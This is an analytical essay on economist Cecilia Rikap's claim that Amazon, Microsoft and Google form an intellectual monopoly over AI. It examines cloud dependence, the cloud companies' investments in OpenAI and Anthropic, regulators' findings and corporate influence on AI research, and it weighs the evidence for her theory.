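# Cecilia Rikap on Big Tech's intellectual monopoly over AI

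## Who Cecilia Rikap is and what she means by an intellectual monopoly

Cecilia Rikap is an economist who studies how large companies profit from knowledge that they did not produce alone. She is an associate professor and head of research at the Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose, part of University College London (UCL). She set out her general theory in *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* (2021) and applied it to digital technology in *The Digital Innovation Race*, written with the Danish economist Bengt-Åke Lundvall. Verso published her latest book, *The Rulers*, in August 2026. According to Verso's page on the book, she drew on 112 interviews at the world's largest firms and on data about venture capital, acquisitions, patents, open-source software and AI conferences.

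The rulers of the title are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the largest sellers of cloud services. Customers of these services rent computing power, storage, software, data and AI models over the internet from a provider's data centres. The three companies hold around 65 per cent of the public cloud market, according to Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy* (2026), a review of the book. Rikap claims that they control AI, and much of the rest of the economy, largely without owning the firms and universities that produce it. She explains how with one concept, the intellectual monopoly, and much depends on how strictly one reads it.

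### How shared knowledge becomes one firm's asset

Rikap treats monopoly as a relation between people, in which a firm holds something that everyone else who needs it cannot get. She finds this idea in England's Statute of Monopolies of 1623, which voided monopoly grants because they harmed the king's other subjects. A company can monopolise oil in this sense, but Rikap (2023) argues in *Capitalism as Usual?* that knowledge is different. Any number of people can use it anywhere at the same time, so a firm that keeps others from it can do so worldwide. Such a monopoly can also arise in any industry, because every production process uses knowledge.

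Rikap's example is Microsoft, which draws on the work of many outsiders. Outside researchers co-wrote 88 per cent of the company's scientific papers between 2012 and 2021, and only 7,700 of the 19,000 people who contributed to its code editor VS Code in 2018 were registered Microsoft employees. Microsoft combines these contributions in a larger project, and it alone can sell the whole because each laboratory or volunteer programmer has only one component. It keeps others out partly with patents and partly with secrecy. For example, customers who rent software in the cloud can use it for years without seeing the code.

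The company earns an intellectual rent from this exclusion, meaning the extra profit that comes from keeping others away from knowledge or data. It spends part of the rent on research, data centres and start-ups, which helps it absorb more outside knowledge, and the cycle repeats with the company further ahead. According to Rikap, machine learning speeds this up because an algorithm improves as it processes more data. Clients who pay to use the service therefore also improve it for its owner.

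An intellectual monopoly is a firm that persistently turns knowledge and data produced with many others into its own intangible assets, and uses those assets to gain economic power. Intangible assets are knowledge, data, software, brands and other non-physical things that a firm can keep exclusive and profit from.

The word "lastingly" separates Rikap's account from the usual economic story, in which an innovator also earns extra profit, but only until rivals copy the invention or the technique spreads through the industry. Rikap thinks the cycle just described turns that temporary profit into a lasting advantage.

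A patent is narrower still, a legal right over one invention for a limited term. Intellectual monopolies collect thousands of patents, but Rikap thinks AI technology is often obsolete by the time a competitor can read the filing. A strong enough firm can also infringe weaker firms' patents, as she says Apple did with those of the chip designer Qualcomm. She mentions in passing that the Chinese company Tencent had overtaken Microsoft in AI patents, but draws no conclusion from this about Microsoft's power.

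Microsoft's Windows ran on 77.3 per cent of the world's desktop computers when Rikap wrote, and she calls this kind of dominance the tip of the iceberg. Market share measures a seller's hold over the buyers of one product, but she is at least as interested in its hold over suppliers, researchers and software developers, some of whom never buy anything from the company. She finds it staggering that the US Congress left Microsoft out when it investigated the market power of the technology giants.

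The term is older than her work. The Italian economist Ugo Pagano wrote of "intellectual monopoly capitalism" in 2014. He focused on the law, arguing that stronger intellectual property rights create a legal monopoly that can extend to the entire world economy. Cédric Durand and William Milberg extended the idea to the organisation of production. In a global supply chain, only the leading firm knows how to fit the parts together, which gives it power over factories it does not own. Durand and Rikap used Apple as an example in *Intellectual monopoly capitalism*, a 2021 article in Social Europe. Apple gave up its Colorado Springs factory in 1996 and its Sacramento factory in 2004, but kept control of nearly every step that its contractors carry out.

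Rikap's contribution is to apply this to the making of knowledge. She told Rémi Noyon (2026), in *Les géants du numérique sont des prédateurs de la connaissance*, that multinationals first outsourced manufacturing, and that today's intellectual monopolies have gone further and outsourced innovation.

### Chokepoints and panopticons

Rikap describes the power of such firms with two terms from international relations, "chokepoint" and "panopticon". Both come from the theory of "weaponised interdependence", which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman developed to explain how a state can turn its ties with other countries against them. A chokepoint is control of one market or input that others cannot do without, which lets a firm threaten to cut them off. A panopticon, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell, is a position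 from which one firm sees the information flowing through a whole network and can plan accordingly. The firm can then organise what others in the network do. Rikap calls the result "control beyond ownership", which means steering a legally independent organisation, and taking part of the value it creates, without owning it.

Rikap discussed several companies in a Green European Journal interview, *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), that help show how her terms apply. A start-up with a few good patents has intangible assets, but Rikap says start-ups do not usually use them to capture economic value. In her 2023 article, larger firms capture value from many start-ups, which in effect work as their research contractors. Owning a patent therefore does not by itself make a company an intellectual monopoly.

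IBM and Coca-Cola have counted as intellectual monopolies for decades, IBM because of its research laboratory and Coca-Cola because of its marketing department, but they fit the definition badly. The company's own employees staff these departments, so it is hard to see who the "many others" are. The central contrast in Critical Takes' *Knowledge predators* (2026), another review of *The Rulers*, is between IBM, which tried to bring the creation of knowledge in-house, and the cloud companies, which leave it outside and control it there. The sensible reading is that capture from outsiders marks the newer kind of intellectual monopoly, and that the older kind only had to keep its intangible assets exclusive and use them to dominate. That makes the category wide. Rikap sorts the world's most valuable companies into those that live off nature, such as oil companies, and those that live off intangible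 assets, and says the second group is larger.

Her case for Unilever is weaker. She says the company has a panopticon because its name is everywhere when you turn over the packets in a supermarket. But selling many brands does not show that Unilever sees the information passing between other firms. Apple's supply chain, which Durand and Rikap called a panopticon in 2021, fits the word much better because Apple coordinates its contractors' work.

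Rikap describes the three cloud companies as the only firms with "multiple chokepoints and the largest panopticon of Western capitalism". She compares the cloud to a supermarket for digital technology, where a business such as Netflix rents thousands of ready-made pieces of software and the owner can see what sells. Durand and Rikap reported that the public clouds of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba held 4.9 per cent of the world's stored data in 2015 and 22.8 per cent in 2020.

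When Rikap spoke to Noyon, she emphasized metadata, the traces that show how customers use a service even if the provider never looks at the content it stores. This is more plausible than the idea that Amazon reads its clients' files, but it is also a smaller claim. Metadata could well reveal which young company is growing fast, but that doesn't establish that anyone could use it to plan a client's business.

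### Why Nvidia is not one of the rulers

Nvidia designs the most advanced AI chips and is the largest company in the world by market value. Rikap grants that it is an intellectual monopoly with a clear chokepoint, but leaves it out of the ruling group. She told the Green European Journal that its power is confined to chip design, and that even its chips end up in the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

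Rikap told Noyon that the fall in Nvidia's share price in 2025 shows how narrow the company's position is. The price fell steeply when the Chinese model DeepSeek appeared and needed less computing power than its rivals. This is weak evidence, because a share price reflects what investors fear at the time, and Nvidia was back at the top of the market when she gave these interviews. Nvidia and the cloud companies also depend on each other, since a cloud company that wants to rent out the best chips has to get them from Nvidia first.

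Nvidia has begun to invest heavily in independent data centres that rent out its chips. Rikap accepts that it is trying to build its own cloud so as not to depend on selling to other big companies, and says this proves how important the cloud is. It may, but she could say the same whether Nvidia succeeds or fails. If it fails, the three cloud companies remain dominant. If it succeeds, she can still say that dominance depends on the cloud, though her list of dominant companies would grow to four.

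By her criteria, whether Nvidia joins the rulers depends on what these new clouds sell. Renting out chips by the hour only extends the chokepoint Nvidia already has, but a marketplace full of other firms' software would let it watch what those firms and their customers do. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem*, mention in passing that Nvidia has bought Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models. That looks like a step towards a panopticon over AI development, though hardly over the whole economy. Nvidia differs from the rulers in how much of the economy it can watch, and it has the money to expand.

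### Is this still capitalism?

Some economists doubt that "capitalism" is still the right word for an economy in which a few firms live by charging others for access. Durand, who has co-written work with Rikap, made this case in *Technoféodalisme* (2020). He argues that capitalism works by economic compulsion, which forces firms to innovate and accumulate. At the digital frontier, he sees profit coming instead from predation, through rents and monopolies that politics makes possible. He concludes that the economy is becoming a different kind of system, and that the closest comparison is feudalism, whose lords also lived by expropriation.

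The writer Evgeny Morozov rejected the premise in a 2022 reply in *New Left Review*. He argues that capitalism has always relied to some extent on means outside the market and used "whatever resources it can mobilize", so predation by technology companies is a continuation of how capitalism already worked. Ruth Aylett, reviewing Durand's book, reports that this objection also reflects a political worry that people who exaggerate the novelty of the digital economy may discard criticisms of capitalism that still apply.

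Rikap's 2023 article takes its title from this debate. She answers "Certainly not" when asking whether this is capitalism as usual, but she rejects Durand's view that the economy has moved beyond capitalism. She argues that firms still exploit workers and that the intellectual monopoly is a "proactive rentier". Unlike a landlord, who can collect rent and do nothing, it must keep spending on research and infrastructure or lose its lead. In her account, capital used to be accumulated by the firm, but the unit of accumulation now includes all the legally independent organisations that need the monopoly's intangible assets and work on its terms. New techniques also spread more slowly because the monopoly holds on to knowledge that would once have passed to everyone else, and she expects stagnation and inequality to follow.

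The dispute depends partly on whether capitalism is defined by wage labour, which favours Morozov's view, or by competitive innovation, which lends support to Durand's. It also raises the factual question of whether these firms must invest to survive. Rikap says they must, and notes that Microsoft ranked fourth in the world for corporate research spending. In the same article, she criticises Microsoft for holding cash and short-term investments worth 95 per cent of its revenue in 2020 and 78 per cent in 2021. By October 2026 the complaint was about too much investment, with Critical Takes describing a bubble that many see as vast and wasteful. This spending fits the description of a proactive rentier well, but not that of a hoarder. It also gives Morozov some support, since companies that spend this much for fear of falling behind look a good deal like ordinary capitalists.

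### What reviewers made of *The Rulers*, and what would count against it

Reviewers have welcomed Rikap's attention to power between companies. In *Big Tech and the rise of intellectual monopolies*, for the LSE Review of Books, Tim Christiaens notes that most recent books on Big Tech deal with the domination of workers, consumers or governments. He credits Rikap with showing how technology companies control other businesses, and compares the result to the Marvel films, which look separate but belong to one owner. The editor of Critical Takes accepts the core argument. He adds that multinationals in other industries put up with the cloud companies' terms because the same tools help them extract more from their own industries, which the word "predator" obscures.

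Jacobin's reviewer calls the book exhaustive and highly original, and uses the word "bold" for its largest claim, that the three companies are "capable of controlling nearly every organization and nation" that relies on digital technology. The claim is bold, but it is about what the companies could do, and a capacity that nobody has exercised is very hard to disprove.

A rich technology firm is not an intellectual monopoly if rivals acquire equivalent knowledge and its extra profit disappears. In that case, it was an innovator with a temporary lead. Nor is it one if its customers and suppliers could leave without losing much, because then it has no power over them, even if it knows a great deal. Both conditions are measurable in principle.

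Rikap does not always leave room for such a result. She argues that secret code strengthens a monopoly, but also that Microsoft strengthened its monopoly by buying GitHub, the largest platform for open-source development, for $7.5 billion in 2018. Her reason is that outside programmers work for free and learn to build on Microsoft's standards. She also thinks Apple strengthened its monopoly when it restricted data collection by other companies' apps. She may be right in each case, but if restricting access and opening it up both confirm the theory, neither is evidence for it, and we have to look at whether competitors caught up afterwards.

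One also needs to know how long "lastingly" is, and her 2023 article gives no figure. Rikap considers IBM to have been an intellectual monopoly for decades, but it still lost its command of the computer industry. The same may happen to Google in search. Rikap quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who wrote in 2014 that Google had faced no real competition in search since the early 2000s. In October 2026, Critical Takes' *Newsletter No 26* (2026) reported that the growing use of "AI mode" in online search was threatening Google's advertising profits. If that money goes to other companies, Google's hold on search will have been a head start that lasted about 25 years. If Google's own AI products win the money back, Google will be a good example of the lasting monopoly Rikap describes.

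## How the three cloud companies are said to control AI firms they do not own

In *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* (2024), a report for the British think tank Common Wealth, Rikap argues that the three cloud companies control AI start-ups much as a franchisor controls its franchisees. A hotel chain, for example, owns the brand, the business methods and any patented equipment. A local owner who joins the chain has to use them at prices the chain sets, and also gives it a share of gross revenue.

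### Investments, credits and marketplace rules

The relationship often begins with corporate venture capital, in which an established company, rather than a specialist fund, invests in start-ups. Rikap argues that this gives the investor early access to technology, direct contact with the founder and a chance to steer research, while stopping the start-up from growing into a rival. Microsoft, for example, had the technology behind ChatGPT months before OpenAI released the chatbot, and built that technology into its own software ahead of competitors.

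Cloud companies also give start-ups and researchers cloud credits, vouchers for their own services. In 2018 Amazon's cloud division, AWS, made 387 such grants to 216 research organisations; 49 of the grants went to the University of California. Rikap thinks the vouchers cost the companies very little, since the code already exists and a small project uses a tiny part of the data centres. The recipient learns to build on one company's tools and will probably stay as a paying customer. She adds that the provider can see which projects succeed and then buy or copy them, though she gives no example of a copied one.

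Once a start-up is on the cloud, using one service leads it to use others. It builds its product around ready-made software whose code it never sees, and that software runs only on the same provider's computing power. Rikap points out that the software is often cheap or free while the computing power is expensive. Outside firms supply part of the software, but the cloud company owns the machines and keeps all the revenue from them.

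A start-up that sells through a cloud company's marketplace must also accept pricing rules. Amazon caps annual price increases on the AWS marketplace and takes one to three months to review each change. In January 2023 the marketplace had 6,783 registered partners, and 2,374 companies sold only one service there. Rikap concludes that most of these sellers depend on Big Tech for their entire turnover. That doesn't follow, because a company with one service on AWS may sell most of it elsewhere.

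She also puts Amazon's transaction fee at 30 per cent, which is wrong for the software services she is describing. Amazon has charged 3 per cent on publicly listed software services since January 2024, four months before her report. Its highest rate is 20 per cent, for some software that customers install on rented servers. A 3 per cent fee is closer to a card-payment charge than to a franchise royalty. The case for control through the marketplace therefore depends on the pricing rules and the computing power that buyers rent along with the software.

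### What the investment data show

Rikap used Crunchbase, a database of company funding, to identify the backers of AI companies that raised money between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and February 2024. Google had backed 136 of these companies, Microsoft 50 and Amazon 39. Two start-up accelerators had each backed more than any of the three cloud companies, Techstars with 253 and Y Combinator with 207. Together, the three had backed at most 225, fewer than Techstars alone.

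These figures count companies, so a token stake counts the same as Microsoft's billions in OpenAI. Rikap doesn't give the total number of AI companies in her sample, so we cannot tell what share of them the cloud companies reached. She also mapped the 150 investors that most often appeared together and found a large technology company in every cluster except those for healthcare. She takes this to mean that large technology companies control most AI start-ups. The map shows that they are well connected, but an investor's influence depends on board seats, voting rights and contracts, and she did not collect data on those.

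Her case is stronger on funding. The three cloud companies provided two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023, or about $18 billion. Microsoft's $10 billion commitment to OpenAI would make up more than half of that $18 billion if the total includes it in full. The money went mainly to a few leading laboratories, so the claim of control depends much more on them than on the hundreds of small firms in the table.

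### Where an invested dollar goes

Amazon agreed in April 2026 to provide up to $15 billion to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in steps of $5 billion that each depend on Anthropic reaching a milestone for computing capacity, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. If Anthropic spends a dollar of Amazon's investment on AWS, Amazon books the dollar as revenue and also keeps the shares it bought. Rikap calls this a "double dip".

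Amazon has to pay for the chips, buildings and electricity that Anthropic uses, so it doesn't get any money for free. Rikap's point that credits cost little to provide holds for a university project that runs on spare capacity, but not for a laboratory that fills whole data centres while suppliers are struggling to deliver them.

The circle also accounts for only part of the money. Microsoft has committed $13 billion to OpenAI and had paid $11.9 billion of it by the time of its annual report for fiscal 2026. In that year alone it took in $24.1 billion from OpenAI, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*. Since that is about twice what Microsoft had paid in, much of it must have come from OpenAI's customers and other investors. This is better evidence for Rikap than the circle, because it shows that a fairly small investment gave Microsoft a claim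 on money that others brought in.

Such arrangements also exist outside the cloud, however. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the chip designer Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic as rent for equipment, and that Anthropic can never draw the money in cash. A supplier that lends to its customer wants to make a sale and may not want to run the customer's business.

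### Is OpenAI a satellite of Microsoft?

Rikap says OpenAI has been a Microsoft "satellite" since 2019, when Microsoft first invested $1 billion in it. She argues that OpenAI cannot train or run its models without Microsoft's computing power, and that this need lets Microsoft steer what OpenAI does.

She also writes that Microsoft owned 49 per cent of OpenAI. The figure came from press reports on the 2023 investment and referred to a capped share of the profits of OpenAI's commercial subsidiary. A non-profit board controlled the subsidiary, and Microsoft said in December 2023 that it owned no part of OpenAI and was only entitled to a share of profits. The 49 per cent gave Microsoft no votes, but the mistake does little harm to her argument, which is about control without ownership.

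Rikap's premise about computing power was sound when she wrote, but it is much weaker now. OpenAI still needs enormous amounts of computing power, but it no longer has to get nearly all of it from Microsoft. It already had contracts with AWS and Google Cloud before it renegotiated with Microsoft in April 2026, as Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) lists $730.4 billion of computing contracts signed by OpenAI, including $250 billion with Microsoft and about $300 billion with Oracle, which is not one of the three cloud companies. These are face values, and most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so the company may end up paying less.

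Rikap writes that Microsoft steered OpenAI by pushing it to stop developing more advanced models and turn an existing one into an application, which became ChatGPT. If so, Microsoft influenced the most important product decision in OpenAI's history. Her other main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had no seat on the board and could not prevent the dismissal. It then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

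Rikap thinks the firing and rehiring of Sam Altman in November 2023 exposed OpenAI as a satellite of Microsoft. Even her own account doesn't support so strong a reading, since in it the board acted first and Microsoft reacted. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees made their threat to quit credible, which probably helped to reverse the firing. Microsoft had real power in an emergency, but that is some way from directing OpenAI's work. It received a non-voting observer's seat on the board afterwards and gave it up in July 2024.

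OpenAI's later contracts count against the claim that it is a satellite of Microsoft. Rikap had cited the ban on offering ChatGPT through other clouds as further proof of unequal power. Under terms Microsoft (2026) announced in April, OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft still holds about 27 per cent of the company, and OpenAI's products still appear first on Microsoft's cloud unless that cloud cannot support them.

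OpenAI will also keep paying Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue until 2030, now up to a fixed total, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). These payments resemble franchise royalties, except that a franchisor is paid because it owns the brand and the know-how. Here OpenAI owns both and licenses them to Microsoft, which contributed early money and machines.

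Microsoft has come to depend on OpenAI as well. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue and more than it made from Xbox. Cutting OpenAI off would therefore hurt Microsoft badly.

### What the regulators found

Competition authorities with access to confidential contracts have also examined whether the cloud companies control these AI firms. UK merger law distinguishes "material influence" over a company's policy from actual control of it. The UK Competition and Markets Authority concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control, so there was no new merger to investigate. In November 2024 it had found that Google did not have even material influence over Anthropic. It also dropped its inquiry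 into Amazon's investment in Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK business was too small to meet the legal thresholds.

Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission described the terms in more detail in January 2025, after studying Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained shares of revenue, some consultation and control rights, and sensitive technical and business information. The AI developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. The staff warned that such deals could make it costly to switch providers and leave other developers short of computing power. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

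The American findings closely match the mechanisms in Rikap's report. The British findings suggest that she overstates the result, at least if "control" has its ordinary meaning. Her own definition is looser, and "material influence" comes close to what she means by steering. On that reading she was right about OpenAI in 2019, but "control" doesn't describe every laboratory that takes a cloud company's money.

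### Anthropic and dependence on all three

Anthropic buys from all three cloud companies and competes with them. According to its amended stock-market filing of November 2026, it has promised to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it leaves the capacity idle. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that these commitments make up about 31 per cent of the $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure Anthropic has signed for. That share understates Google's importance because the total leaves out another $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for capacity on Google's own chips, some of it bought from Google itself.

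None of the three can get its way through shareholder votes alone. The shares that Google and Amazon bought in 2026 carry no votes. The agreements also cap Google's stake at 14.99 per cent and Amazon's at 12 per cent, although each company can waive its own cap. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders keep control through a special class of share.

The financing conditions put subtler pressure on Anthropic. Google can defer part of a further $20 billion if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon's funding depends on the growth of computing capacity. If Anthropic decided to grow more slowly, it would risk losing some of this money. The conditions therefore steer Anthropic to some extent, but towards growth, which it wants anyway, rather than towards any particular product.

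Anthropic describes something like Rikap's panopticon. In a filing, it warns investors that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that "could inform their competitive strategies", according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Companies list everything that might go wrong in such filings, so the warning does not show that any supplier has done this, only that Anthropic's managers and lawyers take the possibility seriously.

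The company has tried to reduce its suppliers' leverage over it. It built software that moves work between different chips and clouds, and it has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceX, in contracts that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after an initial period. It is also setting up data centres that partners will build and manage, with $125.2 billion in rent over five years. It has committed about $11.6 billion to another supplier, Akamai, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

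Depending on one cloud company is different from depending on the three together. If Amazon tried to dictate what Anthropic developed, Anthropic could move some of its work to Google or Microsoft, though it would still owe Amazon the minimum. It currently needs at least one of the three. But they have joint power over Anthropic only if they act alike, and they compete for its business. Rikap would need to show that they coordinate, or that their separate interests push every laboratory in the same direction. The second is more plausible, since all three gain when AI needs more computing power.

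The end of OpenAI's exclusivity with Microsoft fits this pattern, because OpenAI reduced its dependence on Microsoft partly by relying more on Amazon. Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, and OpenAI added $100 billion to an existing $38 billion contract with AWS, according to index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*. Microsoft and Amazon together hold a little over half of OpenAI's listed contracts by value.

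Rikap's figure of 65 per cent for the three companies' share of the cloud market has also remained fairly accurate. Synergy Research Group estimated their shares in the third quarter of 2025 at 29 per cent for Amazon, 20 per cent for Microsoft and 13 per cent for Google, a total of 62 per cent. Amazon had lost some market share since her report and Google had gained some.

The leading laboratories now have bargaining power of their own. Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and then raised a record $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its contract with Amazon equals about 19 per cent of the business AWS has signed but not yet delivered. The laboratories have the most power before they sign a contract. After signing, Anthropic owes minimum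 payments into the 2030s while its own customers can leave, as Kahn (2026) describes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

Most start-ups have nothing comparable to bargain with. Rikap already acknowledged in 2024 that large customers could negotiate better terms by spreading their work over several clouds, but said start-ups had "no way out". Her theory describes these smaller firms better than OpenAI or Anthropic, though she and her readers discuss those two far more.

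### The hard case of open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model may keep its training data secret, but anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model without the cloud companies' permission. Rikap argued in 2024 that the cloud companies still made money from Llama, the open-weight models from Meta, the owner of Facebook. Meta has no public cloud of its own, so Llama ran on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's, and users paid to rent the machines even though the model was free.

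Rikap extended the argument to China in *Heads I Win, Tails I Win* (June 2025), saying that the US cloud companies profit even from DeepSeek. Microsoft sells access to DeepSeek, and its *Annual Report 2025* lists DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral among the suppliers of more than 11,000 models on its AI platform. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* similarly argues that cloud owners are best placed to gain from the demand for computing power, whoever wins the competition between models.

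The argument applies only to customers who rent from these companies, and open weights give those customers other choices. A hospital or bank with suitable servers can run a small model in its own building and pay no cloud company. Large models are harder to run this way. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs a server with several high-end AI chips, which is a poor purchase for a firm that would use it an hour a day. Such a firm will probably rent, but it can rent from Oracle, Akamai or a European provider and run the same model there.

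That freedom to move affects the kind of profit the cloud companies can make. Rikap distinguishes the rent on infrastructure, which she compares to a landlord's, from the intellectual rent on secret code. A cloud company that hosts DeepSeek mostly earns the first kind. It may still earn a great deal, especially while chips are scarce, but it has no exclusive knowledge of the model to keep customers from leaving, so it has to rely on their stored data and other software.

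American companies are already using this freedom to choose Chinese models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that start-ups and large firms, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting them because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, according to The Record. Many of these firms may run the models on American clouds, in which case Rikap is right about who collects the rent. But the three cloud companies did not fund or direct the Chinese laboratories that made the models, so hosting the models gives the cloud companies no control over how they are developed. The committee chairs worried about dependence on the models themselves, and warned that removing them would take years.

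## Who decides what kind of AI is built

Rikap also argues that a few companies decide what AI researchers work on, including researchers they do not employ. *Alternative futures and what is to be done* (Rikap and Lundvall, 2021) describes universities and start-ups as subordinate members of "corporate innovation systems", in which the intellectual monopoly sets the direction of research and therefore collects most of the intellectual rent. In her lecture slides *Planning (AI) innovation*, Rikap uses the stronger term "epistemic totalitarianism" to mean that a few firms impose topics, methods and eventually a way of thinking.

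### The conference network

Rikap's main evidence is a study of presentations at 14 leading AI conferences between 2012 and 2020. AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, so the programmes are a good record of what the field was doing. She looked at which organisations the authors worked for and which ones wrote papers together. The network in her Common Wealth report covers the most frequent presenters from 2018 to 2020.

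Google and Microsoft were the main intermediaries in this network, meaning that they lay on many of the shortest routes between other organisations. For example, if a university in Brazil and a laboratory in Beijing have never worked together but have both written papers with Microsoft, the shortest route between them runs through Microsoft. Rikap argues that an intermediary can influence institutions it has never worked with through the partners they share. Amazon, Meta and several Chinese companies were less central but became more so over the period.

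Rikap (2024) names each company's strategy in *Varieties of corporate innovation systems*, the peer-reviewed version of this research. Microsoft is a "frenemy", because many Chinese organisations and even direct competitors do research with it. Google behaves like a university and concentrates on fundamental AI. Amazon relies on secrecy, absorbing as much knowledge as it can and sharing as little as possible. Facebook has the narrowest network and works mainly on applications.

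Amazon is the largest of the three cloud companies but plays a smaller role in AI research than Google or Microsoft, so its power over AI must come mostly from its cloud. Rikap also writes that Google's ways of appropriating AI research were "not translating into clear business advantages". This fits poorly with her theory, in which the company that directs the research collects the rent. The advantage may have come late, since Google's models are now among the strongest on the market.

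### Shared staff, papers and code

Rikap found about 100 universities and public research organisations with scholars who also worked for Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Meta. A senior professor with such a deal keeps the university post, the prestige and the students, and receives a very large second salary. Google and Microsoft had the most such arrangements, mainly in the United States. The practice has continued since her sample ended. AI World reports a growing number of authors with double affiliations at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conference.

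This is a plausible channel of influence, because professors help decide what their doctoral students study. But Rikap counted institutions, so a university with one such professor counts the same as a university with fifty. Her figure doesn't measure how much academic AI research these people do.

Google also had nine of the 39 members of the NeurIPS organising committee. Rikap concludes that technology companies get to define which papers the conference accepts, which overstates their power. Thousands of reviewers, many of them academics, assess the papers without seeing the authors' names, and committee members also do other jobs, such as organising workshops. Holding nearly a quarter of the seats gives Google influence over how the conference runs, but not the power to decide which papers it accepts.

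Rikap points out that the big technology companies have written thousands of papers with outsiders but share ownership of only about a dozen patents. In *Big Tech knowledge predation and the implications for development* (2020), Rikap and Lundvall argue that many people produce the knowledge and one company ends up owning it. But most papers never lead to a patent, and a company's patents may come mainly from its own engineers. To show that a company had captured its collaborators' knowledge, someone would have to trace its patents back to joint papers and check whether it had left its co-authors out.

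Rikap told the Green European Journal that about 90 per cent of the three cloud companies' research involves outside organisations, which number in the thousands. Because this is a share of the companies' own research, it doesn't show how much of the world's AI research involves them. The figure also needs a comparison, since scientists everywhere write papers with colleagues at other institutions, and a large university might well report a high figure too.

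Open-source software is a more concrete example of shared work and private gain. In 2018, several company projects relied on outsiders, who made up 59 per cent of the contributors to VS Code, 83 per cent of those to React Native, Facebook's toolkit for building apps, and 41 per cent of those to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. These are percentages of people, so a volunteer who corrected one line counts as much as a full-time engineer.

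Anyone can use the resulting code, so the private gain must come from something else. Rikap's best example is Copilot, the coding assistant that Microsoft trained on open-source projects on GitHub. Microsoft sells a product that draws on volunteers' work, and the volunteers cannot inspect how it works. TensorFlow is a weaker example. Rikap says Google made it an industry standard, which encouraged programmers to build things that fit Google's products, but most AI researchers later left it for PyTorch, a rival library from Facebook. Facebook's parent company handed PyTorch to an independent foundation in 2022.

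### From central to in control

A jointly written paper doesn't show who chose the topic. A professor may work with Google because Google wants help with a project, or because the professor already wanted to study language models and Google has the computers, and the co-authorship network looks the same either way.

Rikap's slides come closest to addressing who decides what kind of AI is built by mapping research topics as well as organisations. The map associates Tsinghua University with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and Peking University with large language models. She asks whether China has a division of labour in AI or whether these universities are producing frontier AI "with (for) Microsoft". A map of who works on what cannot answer that question. Answering it would require knowing whether researchers changed topic after they began to work with a company,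 and whether similar researchers without a corporate partner kept theirs.

Universities and companies have influenced each other's work on AI. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that generative AI and its intellectual foundations first appeared in universities. Companies then took them up. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and universities followed their lead.

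Rikap cites Joel Klinger and colleagues, who found in 2020 that private research on methods that need a lot of data and computing power was guiding the whole field. Academics may have followed because the methods worked. Even so, a method that only rich organisations can use at full scale gives those organisations more say over what comes next. This seems to support Rikap's argument better than the network does, because it doesn't depend on anyone at Google steering anyone at a university.

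Conference papers are also public. OpenAI built its GPT models on Google's transformer and released ChatGPT before Google had a comparable product. Google was at the centre of the research network, yet it published work that a competitor needed, which is hard to reconcile with a monopoly over knowledge.

### After 2020

Rikap's network map covers a peak in company participation at these conferences. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), the share of empirical papers with at least one industry author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has declined notably since.

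Funding followed a similar course. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) identified funders from the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten conferences. Companies funded 4 per cent of the papers in 2016, 11 per cent in 2020 and 9 per cent in 2022. Public and non-profit funders supported 51 per cent of the papers between 2018 and 2022. The company figures are probably too low, since authors sometimes forget to thank a sponsor and donated computing power may not appear as funding. The sample also excludes NeurIPS, where Rikap thinks corporate influence is most extreme.

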